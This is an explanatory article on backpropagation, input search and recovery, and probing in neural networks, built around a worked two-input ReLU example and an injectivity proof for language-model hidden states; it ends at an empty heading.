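# Running neural networks backwards: reverse-mode computation, its uses, and what it can show about what a network has learned

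## What it means to run a neural network backwards

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple steps. In an image classifier, the first list holds the brightness of every pixel, and the last holds a probability for each kind of thing the picture might show. The MIT Press Reader's *DeepDream* gives the example of a picture classified as a dog with 99.99 percent probability, with small probabilities for cat, lion and car. Going from picture to probabilities is the ordinary way to run the network. "Running it backwards" is a loose name for several procedures that start from an output, or from some number in the middle, and work towards the input. Training depends on one of them. So do many of the methods researchers use to try to find out what a trained network has learned, though it is much less obvious how far those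 methods succeed.

### From input to output

The units of a network are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the function were linear, each output would be just a weighted sum of the inputs, plus at most a constant, however many layers the network had. The last layer gives the output scores, which a classifier usually rescales into probabilities. Computing the layers in order, from input to output, is called a forward pass.

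Here is a network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units, h1 and h2, and one output score, y:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = 2·h1 − h2

Suppose the input is (3, 1). The first sum is 3 + 1 = 4, which is positive, so h1 = 4. The second is 3 − 1 = 2, also positive, so h2 = 2. The output is 2·4 − 2 = 6, which completes the forward pass. A forward pass through a very large network consists mostly of the same kind of arithmetic, repeated billions of times.

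The weights in this example (1 and 1 into h1, 1 and −1 into h2, 2 and −1 into y) were chosen by hand, but a real network's weights come from training. Training starts with random weights, runs the network on an example and measures the error with a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the desired one. The training program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. What the network has learned is therefore stored in its weights, and nobody has written it down in any other form.

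A language model is a neural network that takes text as input. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. Each layer then updates the list at every position, using information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. The list for one position at one layer is called a hidden state. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) explain in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* that in the common left-to-right design, a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so one forward pass yields one last-layer hidden state per token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the last token's hidden state from that layer alone determines the prediction of the next token. The prediction is a probability for every token in the vocabulary.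 To write a longer text, the program picks a token, appends it and runs the network again.

### Three operations with one name

In the narrowest sense, running a network backwards means doing a backward pass. The researcher first does a forward pass, keeps the activations, and picks one number of interest, such as an output score or the loss. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes how fast that number would change if each activation or weight changed slightly. The general algorithm is called reverse-mode differentiation, or more commonly backpropagation when the function is a neural network. The result is a gradient, which is the list of these rates. In the small network at (3, 1), the gradient of y with respect to the input has two entries, one for x1 and one for x2. If there are several outputs, the rates form a table called the Jacobian, with a row for each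 output and a column for each input. The step from x1 and x2 to h1 and h2 has a two-by-two Jacobian.

A backward pass computes which way, and how steeply, one number would change if another changed a little. No data travels backwards, so the 6 does not turn back into a 3 and a 1. Training needs these slopes for the weights, and methods of explanation mostly use them for the input.

The second operation is a search for an input that gives a chosen output. Given a target, such as a high score for "banana", the search produces an image. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog, described this as turning the network upside down. They started with random noise and changed it bit by bit to raise the banana score. This did not work very well until they also required the image to have statistics like those of natural images, with neighbouring pixels correlated,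 so the finished image depends on both the network and that requirement. The network still runs forwards at every step of such a search, and backward passes usually determine how to change the image next. Researchers can also aim the search at a unit inside the network, which is called feature visualisation. *Feature Visualization* (2017) presents it as a way to learn what a network, or a part of one, responds to.

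Recovery means finding the particular input that produced a given output or hidden state. In the small network, (3, 1) produced an output of 6, but other pairs of inputs give 6 as well. A search succeeds if it returns any of these pairs, while a recovery succeeds only if it returns (3, 1). The same distinction applies to large models. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) warns that an input generated to approximate a language model's output need not resemble the original in any way. Successful recovery therefore depends on how much the output or hidden state narrows down the possible inputs, and in particular on whether the function is injective, meaning that it never maps two different inputs to the same output.

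In practice, one of these operations can be a step in another. Słowikowski and Majewski recovered prompts from the hidden states of GPT-2, a small, older language model. At each position, they adjusted an artificial input vector until the hidden state it produced matched the target, using backward passes to calculate each adjustment. With their most generous settings, they recovered 97.5 percent of 200 ten-token prompts exactly.

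Two other techniques sound like running a network backwards, but neither does so in any of these senses. The "reverse process" of a diffusion model, the kind of image generator that begins with pure noise, is a network trained to remove noise step by step (*Image Generation Models*, 2026). That network runs forwards at every step. The other technique is a language model that reads from right to left. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) trained such models by using an ordinary architecture and reversed text to predict the previous token, and *BayesPrompt* (2026) stresses that the result is an independent model, not a transformation of the forward one.

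### Present, used, and true elsewhere

When does a backward operation show what a network has learned, rather than only how the network behaves near one input?

The small network shows why these can differ. At (3, 1) both sums are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output follows a single simple formula for all nearby inputs. Where x2 is larger than x1, h2 is zero and the output follows a different formula. Someone could describe the network perfectly around (3, 1) and know nothing about the other region. A network with millions of units has an enormous number of such regions.

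"What the network has learned" is also ambiguous, and this causes much of the dispute over these methods. It can mean that certain information is present in the activations. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small separate classifier they train to predict some property from the activations. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical study, gives the example of an English-French translation model. If a probe can identify the input language from the first hidden layer, that layer contains the information. The study also treats successful decoding as a sign that the model could use the information, but this doesn't show that the model does use it.

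Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, different prompts almost surely give a language model different last-token hidden states, so no information about the prompt is lost. If a probe fails, they argue, "it is not because the information is missing". By the same reasoning, when a probe succeeds in reading a fact about the prompt, we learn only that the fact was in an easily readable form, because it had to be present in some form.

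Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found evidence that networks carry information they don't need. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still told past from present with up to 83 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, and it did about as well on networks trained on a normal mixture of tenses. Much of this information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In the simplest design, starting with random vectors instead reduced the probe's accuracy on tense from 84 percent to 60.

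To find out what a network uses, one has to change something and run the network again. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They removed from its final hidden states everything that a linear probe could use to read a given property, then measured how well the model still predicted words. A probe could tell with 85 percent accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but removing that information did not reduce the model's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. Removing fine-grained part of speech lowered accuracy from 94.1 to 12.3 percent, while removing the same number of randomly chosen directions lowered it to 56.5 percent.

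The random control weakens another of Elazar and colleagues' results. Removing grammatical dependency labels meant deleting 738 directions and cut accuracy to 7.1 percent, but deleting 738 random directions cut it to 12.3 percent, so most of the damage came from the number of directions deleted. The null result for phrases is also limited, because it concerns only the last stage of the model, and they suggest that the model may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

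Information can also have an effect where a probe can hardly read it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied an image network trained to count shapes, copying activations from its run on one image into its run on another. In the middle layers, a probe did poorly at reading the total count from the activations at the objects' positions, yet copying those activations changed the network's answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, the probe could read the count more than 90 percent of the time, but copying the activations changed nothing. The study used a single network and very artificial images, and Huang and Chang call their account of the mechanism preliminary, but the mismatch held over 20 pairs of images.

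The word "used" also needs care. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer networks to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read the depth of nesting from the hidden states, but erasing the directions the probe relied on did not change accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Masking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while masking a random link lowered it by 0.014. In a further test, the depth directions did play some part in determining where attention should go, so the safer reading is that the network uses them but can do without them.

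The gap also exists in ordinary pre-trained language models. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe on OLMo-2-1B could read the correct running estimate of a hidden variable, but replacing the activations wholesale did not steer the output.

Failures of this kind are hard to interpret because the tool may be at fault. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an attempt to push a model towards a different answer along a probe's gradient, which changed the answer in none of 400 cases. This was a preliminary check on whether the push worked at all, so the study draws no conclusion in either direction. Sion (2026) similarly argues in *Before the Choice* that a probe's failure to detect something is a result about one probe on one set of cases and does not establish that the thing is absent.

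A correct finding about what the network uses on some inputs does not establish what it would do on others. In the bracket networks, for example, the depth probe worked well on familiar inputs but estimated depth poorly on strings that were longer or more deeply nested than those in training. The networks still closed distant brackets on these strings with at least 99.4 percent accuracy, so their performance did not reveal that the probe had become unreliable.

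Some kinds of evidence on these questions are stronger than others. A theorem covers every network that meets its assumptions, but only those. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues assumes smooth activation functions, so it does not apply to the small ReLU network above. A demonstration such as the banana picture shows that a method can produce a striking result, but not how often it does so or how much of the result reflects the network. Controlled tests are better, because the experimenter knows the right answer beforehand or has a baseline, like the random directions in the BERT study. For methods that make pictures for people to look at, the natural test is an experiment on whether the pictures help people predict the network's behaviour. Claims that certain training examples shaped a prediction should be tested by retraining the network without those examples. For claims about what a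 network uses, intervention gives the most direct evidence available, provided someone has first checked that the intervention can change the output at all.

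## Theory: how a backward pass computes derivatives

A derivative describes the effect of a very small intervention. We can change one number in a network slightly, rerun the network, and divide the change in the output by the change in that number. The derivative is the value this ratio approaches as the change shrinks towards zero. In the small network from the last section, raising x2 from 1 to 1.1 while x1 stays at 3 raises y from 6 to 6.3, so the ratio is 3.

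This method, called finite differences, can compute a whole gradient by changing one number at a time. It takes one run for the original output and another for each number, so a network with a billion weights would need a billion and one forward passes. The results would also be slightly wrong. As *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains, the function's curvature causes errors when the change is large, and the computer's rounding causes them when it is very small. People in machine learning therefore seldom use finite differences, except to check that their gradient code works. A backward pass computes all billion derivatives after a single forward pass, with no error except rounding.

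### The algorithm step by step

A backward pass computes derivatives using the chain rule of calculus. If a small change in x changes h by three times as much, and a small change in h changes y by twice as much, then a small change in x changes y by six times as much. If x affects y by several routes, their effects add up.

In principle, a program could multiply along each route separately and then add the results, but networks have far too many routes. With ten fully connected hidden layers of 100 units each, there are 100 billion billion routes from each input to the output. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, notes that the work of going route by route typically grows exponentially with the depth of the computation. Reverse-mode differentiation avoids this by starting at the output and calculating the part that many routes share only once:

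1. Run the forward pass and store the intermediate values.
2. Set the derivative of the output with respect to itself to 1, and every other derivative to 0.
3. Go through the operations in reverse order. At each one, take the derivative already calculated for its result, multiply it by the operation's local derivative for each of its arguments, and add the product to that argument's total.

Each value's total is complete before the program uses it, because every operation that uses the value comes after it in the forward pass and therefore before it in the backward pass.

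The local derivatives are simple. For a sum, the derivative with respect to each term is 1. For a product a·b, the derivative with respect to a is b, which is one reason to store the values from the forward pass. For ReLU, the derivative is 1 if the input was positive and 0 if it was negative.

In the small network at (3, 1), where h1 = 4, h2 = 2 and y = 6, the backward pass starts with a 1 at y. The derivatives of y with respect to h1 and h2 are their weights, 2 and −1. The sums inside both ReLUs are positive, so each ReLU multiplies its derivative by 1. The input x1 enters both sums with weight 1, so the derivative of y with respect to x1 is 2·1 + (−1)·1 = 1. The input x2 enters the first sum with weight 1 and the second with weight −1, so the derivative with respect to x2 is 2·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 3. This matches the result of changing x2 by hand.

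The same backward pass also gives the derivatives for the weights. Each output weight multiplies a hidden activation, so its derivative is that activation, 4 for one and 2 for the other. Each hidden weight multiplies an input, so its derivative is that input times the derivative at the unit it feeds. For the weights into h1 this gives 2·(3, 1) = (6, 2), and for the weights into h2 it gives −1·(3, 1) = (−3, −1).

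| Quantity | Value in the forward pass | Derivative of y |
|---|---|---|
| y | 6 | 1 |
| h1, h2 | 4, 2 | 2, −1 |
| Output weights | 2, −1 | 4, 2 |
| Weights into h1 | 1, 1 | 6, 2 |
| Weights into h2 | 1, −1 | −3, −1 |
| x1, x2 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |

Any row is easy to check. Raising the first weight into h1 from 1 to 1.01 makes the first sum 4.03 and the output 6.06, so the output rises by six times the change in the weight.

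Software for neural networks does this a layer at a time. Suppose a network has three layers, with Jacobians J1, J2 and J3 at the stored activations. Let u be a row of numbers, one for each output. The backward pass computes

r2 = u · J3

r1 = r2 · J2

r0 = r1 · J1

so that r0 = u · J3 · J2 · J1, which is u times the Jacobian of the whole network. The name for this is a vector–Jacobian product. In the small network, u is just the number 1, the output layer's Jacobian is the row (2, −1), and the hidden layer's has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Multiplying (2, −1) by the hidden layer's Jacobian gives (1, 3), as before. The program never has to write out the Jacobian of the whole network.

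The vector u determines which combination of outputs the backward pass differentiates. For a classifier with scores for cat, dog and car, u = (1, 0, 0) gives the gradient of the cat score, and u = (1, −1, 0) gives the gradient of the cat score minus the dog score. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* notes that the program can run several of these backward passes from one stored forward pass.

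### Why the order of multiplication matters

Multiplying the matrices J3, J2 and J1 gives the same answer from either end, but the amount of work can be very different. Suppose a network has 100 layers of 1,000 units each and a single output. If we start at the output, each step multiplies a row of 1,000 numbers by a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, which takes a million multiplications, or about 100 million for the whole network. If we start at the input, each step multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, which takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method, or about 100 billion in all.

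Forward-mode differentiation starts at the input. In practice, a program computes derivatives for one input at a time, alongside the ordinary forward pass. To find the effect of x1 in the small network, it starts with the direction (1, 0). Both hidden units then change at rate 1, and y changes at rate 2·1 − 1·1 = 1. To find the effect of x2, it starts again with (0, 1), which gives rates of 1 and −1 at the hidden units and 3 at y. The six weights would take six more passes, so forward mode needs eight passes to compute the derivatives that one backward pass computes.

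In general, forward mode needs one pass for each input and reverse mode needs one for each output. Weights count as inputs because the output depends on them. Training has billions of weights and one output, the loss, so reverse mode needs one pass where forward mode would need billions. Forward mode would be the better choice for a function with one input and many outputs.

### What a gradient costs

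Griewank quotes the optimisation researcher Philip Wolfe, who wrote in 1982 that, with some care, calculating a function of n variables together with its gradient usually takes 1.5 times as much computation as calculating the function alone. Wolfe said people commonly and wrongly believed that the ratio was about n + 1.

A product of 1,000 numbers illustrates the saving. Computing it takes 999 multiplications. The derivative with respect to each number is the product of the other 999, so computing each derivative separately would take 998 multiplications, or 998,000 for all 1,000. Reverse mode takes the original 999 multiplications plus two more for each of those on the backward pass, or about 3,000 in total. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, give the general form of this example and observe that reverse mode makes this saving automatically.

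Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved in 1983 that a saving of this kind is always available for rational functions, meaning those made from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In the version that Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation*, cite, computing the derivatives takes at most five times as many arithmetic operations as computing the function. They prove that the same factor holds for programs that also use exponentials, logarithms and ReLU, provided that the program has a single output and every elementary operation, including the derivative of ReLU, costs one unit. Under those conditions,

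cost of the function and its gradient together ≤ 5 × cost of the function.

The bound does not depend on the number of inputs. The 5 comes from the cases that require the most computation, such as an operation with two arguments. The program performs the operation once going forwards, and going backwards it needs at most one multiplication and one addition for each argument, for a total of 1 + 4 = 5 operations.

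Other sources give 3 instead of 5 because they count different operations. Griewank's figure is exactly 3 for polynomials if one counts only multiplications. Gasnikov and colleagues attribute to Baur and Strassen a factor of 3 for rational functions, which counts only multiplications and divisions in which neither number is a constant.

The bound holds only for a program made of known elementary operations, each with a few arguments and derivatives that take little computation. If one step is a physical measurement or a call to somebody else's closed software, the backward pass has no known operations to differentiate at that step. The bound is also on the number of operations, and Griewank warns that the real ratio of running times may be significantly larger.

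Reverse mode's efficiency also depends on the function having a single output. Griewank gives the example of a function that takes a weighted sum of n inputs, applies a sine and multiplies the result by each of m constants. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the function takes about 2,000 multiplications, but its Jacobian has a million entries that are usually all different, so any method needs far more computation to produce the Jacobian than the function itself takes. For a language model, reverse mode gives the gradient of any one token's score in one backward pass, but the gradients for the whole vocabulary would take a separate pass for each token in it.

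Second derivatives take more computation than first derivatives. For a network with a billion weights, the full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, has a billion billion entries. Gasnikov and colleagues estimate that computing it the standard way takes about n times as much computation as evaluating the function, where n is the number of inputs or weights. But multiplying the Hessian by one chosen vector takes only a constant multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the function, so methods that need second derivatives try to use these products instead of the full Hessian.

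### Memory and checkpointing

The main drawback of reverse mode is its memory use. During an ordinary forward pass, the program can discard each layer's activations as soon as it has computed the next layer, and forward-mode differentiation only doubles what it has to hold. A backward pass needs the activations again, starting with the most recent, so the program has to store them. In the small network, it uses h1 and h2 for the derivatives of the output weights, the signs of the two sums for the ReLUs, and x1 and x2 for the derivatives of the hidden weights. Storage therefore grows in proportion to the number of layers. Gasnikov and colleagues call this the bottleneck in training large neural networks.

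Checkpointing reduces storage by repeating some of the computation. In a network with 100 layers of equal size, for example, the program might store the activations of only every tenth layer, as checkpoints. When the backward pass reaches a block of ten layers, the program reruns that block from its checkpoint, stores the activations of all ten layers, and discards them before moving to the previous block. It therefore holds activations for about 20 layers at a time instead of 100: ten checkpoints and ten temporary layers. Storing every fifth or every twentieth layer would raise this to about 25. Each block is recomputed once, which adds up to roughly one more forward pass.

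According to Griewank, a more elaborate schedule can limit the increase in both memory and running time, relative to those of the function itself, to a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. Some networks have reversible layers, which make checkpoints largely unnecessary because the program can recompute a layer's input from its output.

### Who invented it

Griewank, one of several people who came up with reverse mode independently, does not name a single inventor. Seppo Linnainmaa, who was a student in Helsinki in 1970, told Griewank that the idea came to him in a Copenhagen park one afternoon that year. Linnainmaa wanted to know how rounding errors in the middle of a long calculation affect its final result, which he could work out from the derivative of the result with respect to each intermediate value. He published some of this work in English in 1976,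 but he did not present it as an efficient way to compute gradients, and it attracted little attention until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s.

According to Griewank, Ostrowski discovered the method about five years before Linnainmaa and used it for models of chemical processes, and Hachtel and colleagues used a version of it for electronic circuits in the 1960s. Speelpenning reached it in 1980 through work on compilers. Griewank did so in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to name a function whose gradient could not be calculated with about the same amount of computation as the function itself.

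Reverse-mode differentiation came to neural networks by a partly separate route. Paul Werbos developed the method during his doctoral work in the 1970s, had trouble publishing it, and applied it to neural networks in print in the early 1980s. David Rumelhart developed it around 1982 without knowing of the earlier work, and published it with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams in 1986. *Automatic Differentiation* (2015) credits mainly their work with making backpropagation popular, and describes the algorithm as essentially reverse-mode differentiation of a network combined with its loss function.

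People still disagree about who deserves the credit. Gasnikov and colleagues, who wrote their survey to mark Yurii Nesterov's Gauss Prize in mathematics, attribute the general result on how much computation a gradient takes to a 1984 paper by Kim, Nesterov and Cherkassky. They list Wengert, Speelpenning, and Baur and Strassen among the people with related ideas, but omit Linnainmaa. A tribute is bound to favour its subject, but this one credits Nesterov with a theorem about the amount of computation, which is a separate achievement from the algorithm. Linnainmaa has a strong claim to the algorithm, though Ostrowski may have had it first. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams persuaded people to train networks with it, but did not invent it.

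### One backward pass, several uses

The table for the small network contains derivatives for weights, inputs and activations, all computed in one backward pass. Different applications use different rows of the table.

Training uses the derivatives with respect to the weights. Suppose the desired output at (3, 1) is 5, and the loss is half the squared error, (6 − 5)²/2 = 0.5. The derivative of this loss with respect to y is 6 − 5 = 1, so every derivative in the table is also a derivative of the loss. The training program changes each weight by subtracting 0.01 times that weight's derivative. The output weights become 1.96 and −1.02, the weights into h1 become 0.94 and 0.98, and those into h2 become 1.03 and −0.99. A new forward pass gives 5.306, and the loss drops from 0.5 to about 0.05. Training a large model usually involves a more refined rule for the size of each step.

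Generating an input keeps the weights fixed and changes the input instead. The gradient (1, 3) is the direction in which y rises fastest, so a search for a higher score would move the input that way, for example from (3, 1) to (3.1, 1.3), where y is 7. The search for a banana image in the last section consists of many such steps. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* notes that training typically doesn't need the input's gradient. But people trying to explain an output often want exactly that gradient, since they might read (1, 3) as a sign that the output is three times as sensitive to x2 as to x1.

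Researchers who want to trace a computation inside the network look at the activations instead. Here the derivatives are 2 for h1 and −1 for h2, so a small increase in h2 lowers the output. The same algorithm can go back through a whole training run, treated as one long computation, to find how a training example affected the finished model.

### Training without a backward pass

Some researchers train networks without backward passes, partly to save memory. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) points out that reverse mode takes more resources than forward mode because it has to keep a record of the forward pass. A forward gradient uses forward mode to find the slope of the output along one random direction, then multiplies that direction by the slope. At (3, 1), the direction (1, 1) has a slope of 4 and gives the estimate (4, 4), while (1, −1) has a slope of −2 and gives (−2, 2). Neither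 estimate is close to the true gradient, (1, 3), but their average equals it. Two directions are enough for two inputs, but a single random direction gives a very noisy estimate when a network has billions of weights.

Evolution strategies do not use derivatives at all. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the procedure for language models. The program makes N copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and gives each copy a reward according to how well it does. It then updates the weights by

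new weights = old weights + α · (average of reward × noise over the N copies),

where α sets the size of the step and the rewards are first put on a common scale. Noise that led to good results therefore counts for more. Each copy needs only forward passes, and the reward can be anything measurable, such as whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, claim the first successful use of this method to fine-tune (further train) all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. The kind of fine-tuning they studied is usually done with reinforcement learning, which also rewards good answers but normally uses backward passes to update the weights. *Beyond the Best Guess* describes their results as competitive with reinforcement learning in many domains, including mathematical reasoning.

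Pretraining, in which a model learns from scratch to predict text, is harder. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that it requires large populations of noisy copies, and therefore considers methods that try a single random direction with two runs of the model unsuitable for pretraining, although they have worked for fine-tuning. This is unsurprising, since each run returns one number, while a backward pass returns a derivative for every weight with a similar amount of computation. All three papers come from researchers working on evolution strategies. Their fine-tuning results show that an existing model can be improved without a backward pass, but not that a large model can be built without one.

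The training method makes little difference when a researcher uses a backward pass to study what a network has learned. A model trained with evolution strategies is still a program made of the same elementary operations, so the researcher can run a backward pass through it afterwards.

### An exact derivative at one point

Apart from rounding, a backward pass returns the exact derivative, except that it can be wrong at a kink such as ReLU's at zero. ReLU has no derivative there because its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Software still has to return something, and it commonly returns 0. This can give a wrong answer even when the function being differentiated has no kink. For example, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) always equals t, so its derivative is 1 everywhere, but a backward pass that uses this rule returns 0 at t = 0.

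Bolte and colleagues explain that the program nevertheless returns the true gradient almost everywhere, meaning the exceptions take up no volume in the input space, so a randomly chosen point will practically never be one of them. They also prove that deciding whether a ReLU program has a kink at a given point is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general test.

A more serious limit is that the derivative concerns only vanishingly small changes. For a smooth function f, a change of size d along some direction has the effect

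f(new) − f(old) = d · (slope) + (d²/2) · (curvature) + further terms,

and a backward pass supplies only the slope. For small enough d the other terms hardly matter, but nothing in the gradient shows how small that is.

Even in this small network, predictions from the gradient can be wrong for two reasons. At (3, 1), the derivative for x2 is 3, so raising x2 from 1 to 5 should raise y by 12, to 18. The actual output is 16, because h2 reaches zero when x2 reaches 3 and stays there. Errors can also arise when two changes interact. If the first weight into h1 and the output weight on h1 each increase by 1, their derivatives, 6 and 4, predict an output of 16. The actual output is 19, because the larger output weight also multiplies the increase in h1.

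In the training step above, subtracting 0.01 times each derivative reduced the loss from 0.5 to about 0.05. Subtracting 0.1 times the same derivatives would have raised the loss to 14.6, with an output of −0.4. The gradient was correct in both cases, but it describes the effect of small changes only, and the second step was too large. The usual way to check whether a change is small enough is to make it and run the network forwards again.

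## Theory and recovery tests: whether an input can be recovered

A gradient can't turn an output back into the input that produced it. That would take an inverse, a function that undoes the network, and most networks don't have one.

### Many inputs for one output

The preimage of an output is the set of all inputs that give it. In the small network, the preimage of 6 consists of two half-lines. When both sums are positive, the output is 2(x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2), or x1 + 3·x2, so every such point with x1 + 3·x2 = 6 gives 6, including (3, 1), (6, 0) and (9, −1). When x2 is larger than x1 and x1 + x2 is positive, h2 is zero and the output is 2(x1 + x2), so every such point with x1 + x2 = 3 gives 6, including (1, 2) and (0, 3). The half-lines meet at (1.5, 1.5). Someone who knows only that the output was 6 cannot tell which of these points was the input.

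An output of 0 narrows down the input even less. Whenever x1 ≤ −|x2|, neither sum is positive, so both hidden units are zero and so is the output. These inputs fill a wedge of the plane, and some points outside it, such as (3, −1), also give 0. The gradient is zero throughout the wedge, so a search that started there would have no direction to move in.

The network loses information at the ReLU and at the last step, which combines two numbers into one. At (3, 1) the hidden activations are 4 and 2, which still determine the input, because x1 is half their sum and x2 is half their difference. Only the last step loses the input in this case. At (1, 2) the activations are 3 and 0, and the 0 could have come from any x1 − x2 that was not positive, so ReLU has already lost the input in the hidden layer. Image classifiers lose information in both ways on a much larger scale. A typical one turns about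 150,000 numbers into 1,000 scores, and any continuous function that does this must give some different images the same scores.

### Small errors and large mistakes

Recovery can fail in practice even when no two inputs share an output. Suppose two units compute

a = x1 + x2

b = x1 + 1.001·x2

Subtracting gives x2 = 1,000·(b − a), so a and b together always determine the input, which makes the function injective. The input (3, 1) gives a = 4 and b = 4.001. If noise raises b by 0.01, to 4.011, the formula returns x2 = 11 and x1 = −7. Anyone who measures the outputs with an error of 0.01 therefore can't distinguish (3, 1) from (−7, 11).

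Mathematicians call a problem well-posed if a solution exists, there is only one, and small errors in the data cause only small errors in the solution. Wang, Valavanis and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches*, say that inverting a neural network usually fails at least one of these conditions, and that in practice the most pervasive difficulty with such problems is instability. The standard remedy is regularisation, which looks for the input x that minimises

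mismatch between the network's output for x and the observed output + ρ · penalty on x.

The penalty expresses what the researcher expects of the input, such as smoothness in a photograph, and ρ sets how much that expectation counts. The penalty makes the answer stable but also partly determines it. If we penalise the squared length of the input in the small network and make ρ very small, an output of 6 gives (1.5, 1.5), the point in the preimage closest to zero. We would get the same answer whether the real input was (3, 1), (1, 2) or (9, −1).

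Regularised inversion has a convergence proof for single-layer networks. According to Wang and colleagues, the recovered input approaches the true one as the noise shrinks to zero, provided that ρ shrinks at a suitable rate and the true input meets a technical condition. When the penalty is half the squared length, the true input must be a weighted sum of the rows of the layer's weight matrix. This excludes inputs with any component that the layer's weights cancel out, which nobody could recover from the output anyway. They believe this is the first rigorous proof of its kind that does not require a differentiable activation function. The method also gives good reconstructions for networks with several layers in their experiments, but a full convergence theory for those networks is still an open problem.

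### Networks built to have an inverse

It is also possible to build a network entirely from layers that have exact inverses. An additive coupling layer splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = a

b′ = b + m(a)

where m is any function, usually a small neural network. Two more lines undo it:

a = a′

b = b′ − m(a′)

This works because a passes through unchanged, so the program can compute m(a) again and subtract it. The function m does not need an inverse. If m squares its input, (3, 1) becomes (3, 10), and subtracting 3² from 10 gives back the 1, even though 3 and −3 have the same square. One layer changes only half of the numbers, so the next layer swaps the roles of the two halves.

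von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, gives normalizing flows and reversible residual networks as examples of designs that are invertible by construction. A normalizing flow is a stack of invertible layers that a researcher trains to turn data, such as photographs, into random numbers with a simple distribution, such as a bell curve. Passing new random numbers through the inverse layers then produces new images. A flow also gives an exact probability density for any image x:

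log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J|

Here z is the flow's output for x, and J is the flow's Jacobian at x. The determinant of J measures how much the flow stretches or shrinks volume. For an additive coupling layer the determinant is 1, so that term disappears.

The drawback is that every layer must output as many numbers as it receives, so a network made only of such layers can't reduce an image to a single label. Invertibility doesn't depend on training, so a coupling layer with random weights in m is exactly as easy to undo as a trained one.

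### Why different prompts get different hidden states

Ordinary language models have no such guarantee built in, and some of their components lose information when applied to arbitrary vectors. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the mean from a list of numbers before rescaling it, so (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) give the same result. Researchers therefore often assumed that a language model discards part of its prompt.

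But a prompt is not an arbitrary vector. It is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, up to some maximum length, so there are only finitely many prompts. GPT-2 Small gives each of them a last-token hidden state of 768 numbers, and a finite set of points in a space that large has no need to overlap. In October 2025, Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the points almost surely do not overlap in models that read from left to right. If r(s; θ) is the last-token hidden state for prompt s in a model with weights θ, then

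if s ≠ s′, then r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ).

"Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random weights with which training starts. The proof has three steps.

For two fixed, different prompts, the squared distance between their hidden states is a function of the model's weights, and the prompts collide when it is zero. Every component of the model is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near any point. Combining real-analytic functions gives another one, so the squared distance is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, if a model had a single weight w and gave two prompts the hidden states w and w², they would collide only at w = 0 and w = 1. A weight drawn from a bell curve has zero probability of being exactly 0 or 1.

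**Random starting weights.** The last step is to show that the distance between two prompts' hidden states is not zero for all weights, which takes only one choice of weights that makes it nonzero. If the prompts differ in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues choose weights that reduce the last hidden state to that token's vector plus a marker for its position. If the prompts differ earlier, they set one attention head so that the last position copies information almost entirely from the first place where the prompts differ. The hidden states differ in both cases, so the set of weights that makes the two prompts collide has zero volume. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the set of weights that produces any collision also has zero volume.

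A training step could in principle move a whole region of weights onto the colliding set. With a loss of w²/2, for instance, a step of size 1 sends every w to 0, while a step of size 0.5 only halves it. Nikolaou and colleagues show that for step sizes between 0 and 1, an update can bend and stretch regions of weights but almost never flattens them. The weights therefore still have a spread-out distribution after any fixed number of steps, and the probability of a collision remains zero. The argument also applies to training on small random batches of examples.

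von Strauss extends the result to the last-token state at every layer and to other smooth training rules such as Adam, a common refinement of gradient descent.

### What the theorem leaves out

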